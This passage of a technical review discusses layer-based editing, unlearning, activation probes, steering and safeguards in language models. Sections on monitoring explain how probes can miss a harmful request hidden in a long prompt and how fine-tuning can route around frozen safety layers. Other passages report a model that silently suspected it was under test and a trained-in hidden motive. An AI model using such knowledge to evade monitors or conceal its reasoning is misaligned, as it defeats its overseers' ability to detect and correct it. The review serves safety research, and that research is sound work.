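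Networks with known parts could show how often the test goes wrong. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides one in which every MLP output is a combination of a few vectors from a known dictionary. Transcoders did better than sparse autoencoders on this network by every measure, which is some evidence that they can find a network's real parts when those parts are sparse. Researchers could train CLTs of several sizes on such a network, count the known steps each one skips, and see whether CLTs with larger dictionaries skip more.

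## Editing or removing knowledge at chosen layers

If a model recalls a fact at certain layers, it seems natural to change the fact by changing the weights of those layers. Several methods for correcting facts in language models rely on this inference, as do some methods for unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model without training a new one.

The latest tests give the inference mixed support at best. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in weights chosen in advance. The strongest current removal method suppressed the details almost as well as a method restricted to those weights, even though its changes were barely concentrated there. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that restricting a method to the right weights worked no better than restricting it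 to the wrong ones. Both results fit findings from 2022 and 2023, when researchers traced facts to particular layers and then found that editing other layers worked about as well.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They record every activation during a normal first run. In the second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third run repeats the noisy one but restores the original activation at one token and one layer. If this makes "Seattle" likely again, that activation must carry information that matters to the answer.

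Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring an MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output there recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then fixed the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring a state from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one from higher layers still did. This is good evidence of a serial dependency, because what the lowest layers contribute has to pass through the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle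 MLP could hold any fact, partly because earlier work had found that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats $W$, the last weight matrix of one MLP, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject, by averaging the activations inside the MLP at the subject's last token over 50 short random contexts.
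2. Find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in this search discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change $W$ so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to keep the change away from directions that many other facts use. In a simplified example without $C$, an edit that changes the value for the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (0, 3) adds (−2, 3) to the output for that key and nothing to the output for the key (0, 1). The output for the key (0.5, 1) gets half of the change, so the edit may also affect subjects with similar keys.

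Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert false statements into GPT-2 XL, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The false answer became more likely than the true one for practically every edited statement and for 96% of paraphrases. On related subjects that should not have changed, the model still preferred the true answer in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before the edits. Edits made at layer 18 carried over best to new wordings. This is close to the peak that causal tracing found at layer 15, which the researchers took as support for their account.

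### Why the traced layer need not be the best one to edit

That agreement is between averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew. Editors usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model. Tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME still edited them successfully. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

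This comparison left little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more in these tests, and the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal copied the tracing experiment, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

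Causal tracing can locate a fact in some layers while ROME succeeds in editing it at others, because every layer writes to the same stream. Suppose that layers 4 to 9 each add 1 unit in favour of "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle", and attention at layer 20 copies the total to the end of the prompt. An edit that adds 10 units in favour of "Paris" at layer 2, 6 or 15 will change the answer, as long as no layer between the edit and layer 20 cancels it. Tracing the original model would still point to layers 4 to 9. This may also explain why edits fail at the last layer, where no attention remains to carry a change from the subject to later tokens.

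Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They found this surprising because they wrote that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Experiments with middle layers make it less surprising, since swapping neighbours there changes a fairly small share of predictions. An edit at one layer can still be incomplete if the model stores a second copy of the fact for the second hop of a chained question.

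### Disrupting one layer on hazardous topics

Unlearning for safety has a broader aim than editing, because it tries to remove a whole subject without a list of every fact in it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They also introduced a removal method for the first two, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). If $h(x)$ is the model's activation after layer $\ell$ on text $x$, RMU trains the model to minimise

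$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\mathrm{hazardous}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\mathrm{ordinary}}) - h_{\mathrm{original}}(x_{\mathrm{ordinary}})\rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ is random and has length 1, and $c$ sets how long the target should be. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps activations on Wikipedia text where they were. Training changes only the MLPs of layer $\ell$ and the two layers below it. Scores on the questions fell close to the 25% that guessing would give, with little loss on MMLU:

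| Model | Biology, before → after | Cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Li and colleagues chose the layer by trying different ones, from the third through the last, rather than by looking for the layers where the models recall biology. They settled on layer 7 for Zephyr and Mixtral and layer 15 for Yi. They attribute the method's success to later layers having difficulty processing unusually long activations from an early layer. This would work wherever the knowledge was. They also warned that changing only three layers may obscure knowledge instead of removing it. Further training brought the removed knowledge back, and the method damaged harmless knowledge of introductory virology and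 computer security.

Later work supports the view that the best layer for RMU depends more on the size of activations than on where knowledge is. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that RMU was less effective at middle and late layers because its target length, $c$, was fixed (at 6.5 for Zephyr). When activations were already longer than the target and had to shrink, training failed to converge. Scaling the target to the length of the original activations made the method work at most layers. If layer 7 had worked because the knowledge was there, a change of scale should not have made so many other layers work.

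Results on the best depth don't fully agree. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared layers 11, 22 and 33, found that the deepest made training unstable, and recommended layer 22. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treated the target layer as a setting to tune, separately from the layers that training changes.

Some evidence also suggests that RMU may not remove knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The models still did badly on the hazardous questions but became more truthful on a separate benchmark, which looks more like redirecting the residual stream than erasing what the MLPs store. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that standard RMU mostly changes activations along their dominant directions, where later training easily reverses the change, and proposes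 changing them only along minor directions. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features alike and so can harm knowledge that overlaps with the target.

### Targeting the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) chose which layers to edit by their role in factual recall, which earlier research had divided into two steps. In fact lookup, MLPs add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the stream at the subject's tokens. In attribute extraction, later heads and MLPs turn that information into an answer. If an edit damages only extraction, the sport is still in the stream, and the model may retrieve it through other components when the question is worded differently.

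To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer. Accuracy rose quickly over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B, and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For a dataset of more varied facts, where such classifiers would not work, they first found the components that write the answer directly and then the MLPs that feed those components most. They then compared training only the lookup MLPs with training other parts of the model. The other choices included the parts that causal tracing selected, and those that attribution patching, a faster approximation of it, selected. These are the results of making models forget which athletes play basketball, in percent:

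| Parts of the model that training changed | Correct sport, usual wording | Correct sport, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Parts that causal tracing selected | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Parts that attribution patching selected | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

When attribution patching chose which parts to train, the models never gave the right sport in the usual wording but chose it 77% of the time in a multiple-choice question. The two-step account predicts this if those parts mainly do extraction, and Guo and colleagues found that attribution patching favoured later MLPs. After edits that gave individual athletes a false sport, retraining on the true sports of half the athletes recovered about 20% of the others when the edits had targeted lookup, and up to 63% when causal tracing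 had chosen the parts to edit.

Changes made by training the whole model, all the MLPs or even randomly chosen parts resisted retraining nearly as well as changes made by training only the lookup layers. Training the whole model was also not far behind on the multiple-choice test. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that output-based tracing picks poor targets than that the lookup layers are uniquely good ones.

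The layers RMU changes in Zephyr, 5 to 7, fall roughly within the lookup band of these models, which are similar in size to Zephyr. Some of RMU's effect could therefore come from damaging lookup. But the lengths of the activations also explain why early layers suit RMU, so the overlap is weak evidence that it damages lookup.

### Tests with a known location

All of these experiments relied on inferring where the knowledge was, whereas Lee and colleagues chose where to store it. They first trained a model normally on questions about some fictitious authors, then taught it about others while changing only a random 10% of the vectors that its MLPs can write. Afterward, they ran four unlearning methods, including RMU, restricted either to those vectors or to a different random 10%.

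The two versions did about equally well at forgetting the target authors while keeping the rest. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the score for this trade-off was 0.502 with the right vectors and 0.506 with the wrong ones, and no difference in the study was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also trained the MLP outputs at each layer to match those of a model that had never seen the target authors, and the wrong vectors could match them about as well as the right ones. As with ROME, a change in one place can compensate for information that remains in another.

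Boglioni and colleagues scored how well the size and direction of each weight's change picked out the weights that stored the details, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in a model with a billion parameters, the best existing method scored 0.515, and a simple method restricted to the weights that stored the details scored 0.915. They also tested whether the knowledge came back after further training on other people's details, and the simple method leaked the fewest email addresses. AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME, leaked many and struggled to remove some people's details without damaging those of others. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, had similarly found, without planting any knowledge, that existing methods hardly altered the vectors that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed them while the model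 ran.

The two planted-knowledge studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues measured the model right after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured it after more training. Finding the right location plausibly matters little for suppressing knowledge and more for preventing its return after more training. The evidence that it helps prevent this return is limited, because the restricted method in *LACUNA* differed from its rivals in training objective as well as location, and for phone and licence numbers the best ordinary method resisted recovery equally well. Both studies also scattered the planted knowledge at random over many layers, so they test whether finding the right weights helps but provide little evidence on whether ordinary training gathers facts into a band of layers.

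### Enough to change the answer, or the place of recall

A researcher can show that changing a band of layers is enough to change what a model says by changing only those layers and checking the model's answers, including answers that should stay the same. RMU passes this test at layer 7 of Zephyr, and ROME passes it at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tried in GPT-J. Since so many layers pass, passing can't show that the model recalls the fact at a particular one.

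The other claim is that the band is the stage where recall happens. If so, the fact should be missing from the stream below the band and appear within it, and later layers should depend on it. Blocking the band's output should cause failures however someone asks for the fact. Meng and colleagues provided part of this evidence by freezing the middle MLPs, and Guo and colleagues provided more, at least for sports, with classifiers and multiple-choice questions.

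ROME can edit layer 15 to override a fact that the model normally recalls at layer 6, so a successful edit at one layer does not refute the claim that recall happens at another. Similarly, a drug can stop a signal by blocking a neuron's receptors, even though the neurotransmitter is released in a separate, earlier step.

The first claim is enough for correcting one answer, but keeping hazardous knowledge removed requires knowing every place that can still supply it. Finding one recall stage does not rule out copies elsewhere.

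## Monitoring, steering and protecting a model at particular layers

Unlearning and editing change the knowledge stored in a model. Other safety methods act on what the model is processing, and developers have to choose a depth for these too. They monitor activations for signs of misuse, steer a model by adding vectors to its residual stream, and train it so that its safeguards are harder to remove or bypass. These methods vary a lot in how much they rely on a particular step happening at the chosen layer.

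### Probes on one layer or on all of them

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the residual stream and estimates, for example, how likely it is that a user wants help with a weapon. The simplest kind learns one direction $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$p = \sigma\left(w^{\top} x^{(\ell)} + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The model computes the residual stream anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 46-layer model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

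Researchers usually choose a probe's layer by trying many. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested all 32 layers of a model and kept the earliest one with the highest AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. The search used mass-mean probes, which need no iterative training because their direction runs from the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also searched for a layer, in Llama 3.3 70B. Both searches used only training data, so the choice of layer could not inflate the test scores.

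A search like this always finds a best layer, even if nothing special happens there. If the AUROC is 0.97 at layer 17 and 0.96 at every other layer from 12 to 25, the search picks layer 17, but the information is available across the whole range.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published research behind their production probes, which read different numbers of layers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a single layer halfway through the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and trained a linear probe on it. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1%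 of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and every version with fewer layers did worse. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation, so the direct evidence for using all layers comes from one model and one kind of misuse.

At least three explanations fit equally well for why an all-layer probe might do better. If layers are stages, different layers may hold different products, such as the topic of a request in one band and its purpose in another. Lawson and colleagues found the same feature active at different layers for different tokens, so a probe on one layer would miss some of its appearances. An all-layer probe also has many more weights (46 times as many in the example above), and may fit the task better for that reason alone.

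Reading several layers also recovers information that the running sum hides. If a probe reads 5 along some direction after two layers, it cannot tell whether they added 2 and 3 or 4 and 1. A probe that puts the weights $w$ on layer $\ell$ and $-w$ on the layer below gets

$$w^{\top}x^{(\ell)} - w^{\top}x^{(\ell-1)} = w^{\top}u_\ell$$

which is what layer $\ell$ added. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, make a similar argument about measuring how uncertain a model is. They rank four places to look by how much information each carries: the updates that components write, the stream, the token probabilities and the meanings of sampled answers. In one of their illustrations, a small model's sampled answers to a maths question all agreed on the same wrong answer, which looks like confidence, while its stream lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

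The best layer to monitor also depends on how powerful the detector is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), retrained only a model's final layer to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, while linear probes on intermediate activations roughly matched a classifier 2% of the model's size. A whole layer of computation can therefore extract a lot of information from late activations, even if a single direction there would not be enough.

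The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. All of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained read the same depth of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their results differed enormously when the attack sat inside a very long prompt:

| Classifier | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
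| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe over a sliding window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Averaging token scores over a long input can hide a short harmful request. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is about −1, but a ten-token window within the request averages +5. This failure could easily look like evidence that the layer lacked the information, even though it was present at a few positions.

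In production, probes usually work alongside larger classifiers. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, whose score is combined with the probe's. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability. One reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier is that their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Attackers can still evade activation monitors, sometimes with inputs that make harmful processing look harmless.

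### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy of the model to describe an activation in words. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

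Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, the method's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. In real conversations, the figure was under 1%. In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

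The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes mention phrases that the text doesn't contain. False claims about the text are easy to check, but false claims about the model's reasoning are not, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, adds that the descriptions depend on the layer examined, and that editing a description changed the model's output in specific examples. These changes are evidence that the model used the information in those cases. Accurate reconstruction alone would not be evidence of this.

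The choice of layer matters more here than for a probe because the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens each, describing all 50 layers at every token of a 100-token reply would take 1.5 million tokens. A lens takes much less compute because it needs only one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens that Wang and Reid had used on looped models. The original lens averages over many positions in the text, some of which give very noisy results. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate map to each cluster and combines the maps with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad ones. In their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

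Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But Anthropic considers its text descriptions too expensive for large-scale monitoring while a model is training.

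### Steering and the appeal of the middle layers

Steering adds a vector to the stream while the model runs:

$$x^{(\ell)} \rightarrow x^{(\ell)} + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as ones the model refuses and ones it answers, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Researchers can add the scaled vector at one layer or several.

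The best layer for a probe may be a poor place to steer. Suppose layer 24 writes a clear signal that the user is angry, but the heads that set the tone of the reply are in layer 18. A probe at layer 25 would detect the anger, but adding the same direction there would not change the tone, because those heads have already run. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its steering layers separately from its probing layer.

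Steering sometimes fails even though a probe works. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, before the model had produced a token. In models with more than 410 million parameters, however, the model's output confidence detected them at least as well. Steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. One plausible reason is that the signal marks a missing fact, and steering along that direction cannot supply it.

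Researchers who steer often find that a layer somewhere in the middle works best. This might mean that the model chooses its behaviour there, but a simpler explanation is available. Near the bottom of the stack, the stream may not yet represent the concept in the form that later layers read. Near the top, few layers remain to act on it. Suppose that in a 32-layer model the first factor rises steadily with depth, the second falls steadily, and the effect of steering is their product:

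| Layer | How fully the stream represents the concept | Share of layers still to come | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 28 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

No layer in this example does anything distinctive, yet steering works best exactly halfway up.

If layers 14 to 16 are a stage that uses the concept to choose between refusing and answering, steering should instead work about equally well at any layer just below them and fail abruptly above them. Researchers would have to check each prompt separately, because averaging over prompts can make abrupt drops look gradual. They could also add the steering vector at layer 13 and subtract it after layer 16. If the behaviour still changed, something in those three layers must have used it.

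Using the same $\alpha$ at every depth makes late layers look harder to steer than they are, because the residual stream usually grows with depth and a vector of fixed length then changes the stream's direction less. Dang and colleagues found this when they rescaled the targets for unlearning. Adding the vector at several layers can make steering look easier than it is, since five additions of strength $\alpha$ leave five times as much in the stream as one addition, unless later layers remove some.

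Steering across a range of layers can still be useful if the model tends to undo the change, as Ouro did in Wang and Reid's experiments. But if the change has to be reapplied continually, it is hard to argue that the first layer steered determined the outcome.

### Freezing a band of safety layers

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new training data seem harmless. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that a small band of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model is crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. The researchers located this band by comparing the residual stream on pairs of normal questions with the stream on pairs that mixed a normal and a malicious question. The two kinds of pair look about equally similar in the lowest layers, but a gap opens over the next layers. The researchers set the band's edges more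 precisely by scaling its weights up or down and measuring how often the model refused harmless questions. Keeping the band's weights fixed during fine-tuning preserved more of the model's safety than training all the weights.

The gap between the pairs is good evidence that the two kinds of question become separable in the band, and the scaling experiments show that the band affects refusal. These results don't establish that freezing the band will preserve refusal during fine-tuning, because every other layer can still change. Suppose the band writes a signal of 1 for a malicious question, and a later layer multiplies it by 3 and adds the result to the score for refusing. If fine-tuning changes that 3 to −1, the signal will push the model towards answering, although the frozen band still writes a 1.

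*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) makes a less demanding use of the same idea. It identifies safety-sensitive layers and uses their activations to find training examples that would weaken the model's safety, so that developers can remove them before training. The activations at those layers must distinguish risky examples from others, but the model's safety doesn't have to be located there.

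There is also evidence that training can improve safety without repairing the parts that caused the problem. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router at each layer chooses the experts for each token. Against three kinds of jailbreak, the original model gave harmless responses 10–47% of the time. Fine-tuning all of the weights raised this to 99–100%. When the fine-tuned model had to use the original model's routing while reading the prompt, the rate fell to 54–61%, so much of the improvement had come from sending dangerous prompts to different experts. With a method designed to repair the unsafe experts themselves, the rate was still 94–96% after the original routing was restored.

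This result is about experts rather than layers, and it gives evidence both for and against the safety layers proposal. Some experts mattered enough that repairing them gave robust protection. But ordinary training achieved almost perfect scores by bypassing the unsafe experts, and a developer could not have distinguished the two cases from the scores alone. Further training might likewise bypass a frozen band of safe layers.

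### Derailing harmful processing

Representation rerouting, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), tries to make harmful processing fail partway up the stack. It fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful text point away from where they used to point, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same. If $h$ is an activation at a chosen layer and $h_{\mathrm{original}}$ is the same activation before training, the loss on harmful text is

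$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(h,\; h_{\mathrm{original}}\right)\right)$$

The rerouting loss equals the cosine similarity between the old and new activations when that is positive, and is zero otherwise. RMU, the unlearning method, pushes activations towards one fixed random vector, whereas rerouting allows any direction whose cosine with the old one is zero or below. In models with 32 layers, the researchers applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small additions to the weights of the layers up to 20.

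They tested the method with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. They compared it with probes that read the activations and stop the output when they detect harm. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No extra defence | Two kinds of harmfulness probe | Representation rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
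| Mistral 7B | 88.7 | 18.0 and 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5 | 11.6 and 9.1 | 2.5 |

Rerouting gave the most protection, but the probes gave most of that protection without changing the model. So most of the benefit on this attack required only that harmful processing be recognisable in the activations.

The success of rerouting is weak evidence that harmful processing takes place at layers 10 and 20. The residual stream carries almost everything a later layer can use, so scrambling it at any depth should disrupt the computation that follows. Retraining also often made the activations much longer, although the loss did not require this. Li, Pan and colleagues thought RMU worked because it produced unusually long activations, and these would be hard for later layers to process whatever the chosen layer normally does.

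The training data included refusals that the model should keep giving. When the researchers left these out, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its general ability.

### What each method assumes

A safety method that acts at a chosen layer may assume that the relevant information is present there, that the model's choice of behaviour happens there, or that nothing elsewhere can rebuild or bypass what the method changes. Presence is the easiest to establish, because a probe tests it directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns against concluding too much from it. The assumption that nothing can bypass the change is the hardest, since it is a claim about the rest of the network and about future training. The methods need these assumptions in different combinations:

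| Method | Information is present | The choice happens there | Nothing can rebuild or bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and text translation | Yes | No | No |
| Screening of training data | Yes | No | No |
| Steering | Not strictly | No, but later layers must respond to the vector | Partly, since later layers must not cancel the change |
| Freezing safety layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation rerouting | Yes | No | Yes |

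Probes would still work if transformers had no stages at all. In the hand-built network, where no single layer computes the ANDs, a probe at the top would still read the right answer. Steering would also work, provided that some later layers read the added direction, but the best depth would be a practical setting that developers have to find again for each model and perhaps for each kind of prompt.

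Freezing layers to protect a model depends more than monitoring or steering does on the layers being distinct stages. If many layers each contribute a little to a refusal, freezing six of them leaves the others free to change, and the protection lasts only as long as fine-tuning happens not to disturb the others.

Rerouting requires the residual stream to be a bottleneck, but it doesn't require layers to be stages. In a standard transformer, a layer above 20 receives whatever the stream contains after layer 20, so it has little from which to rebuild the harmful processing unless the streams at other tokens still hold the information. The stream is less of a bottleneck in newer designs. With full attention residuals, layer 30 can read what layer 3 wrote without going through layer 20, and in Huginn the prompt re-enters the loop at every pass. Scrambling the stream at one point in either design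 would leave a second route open, which developers would also have to block.
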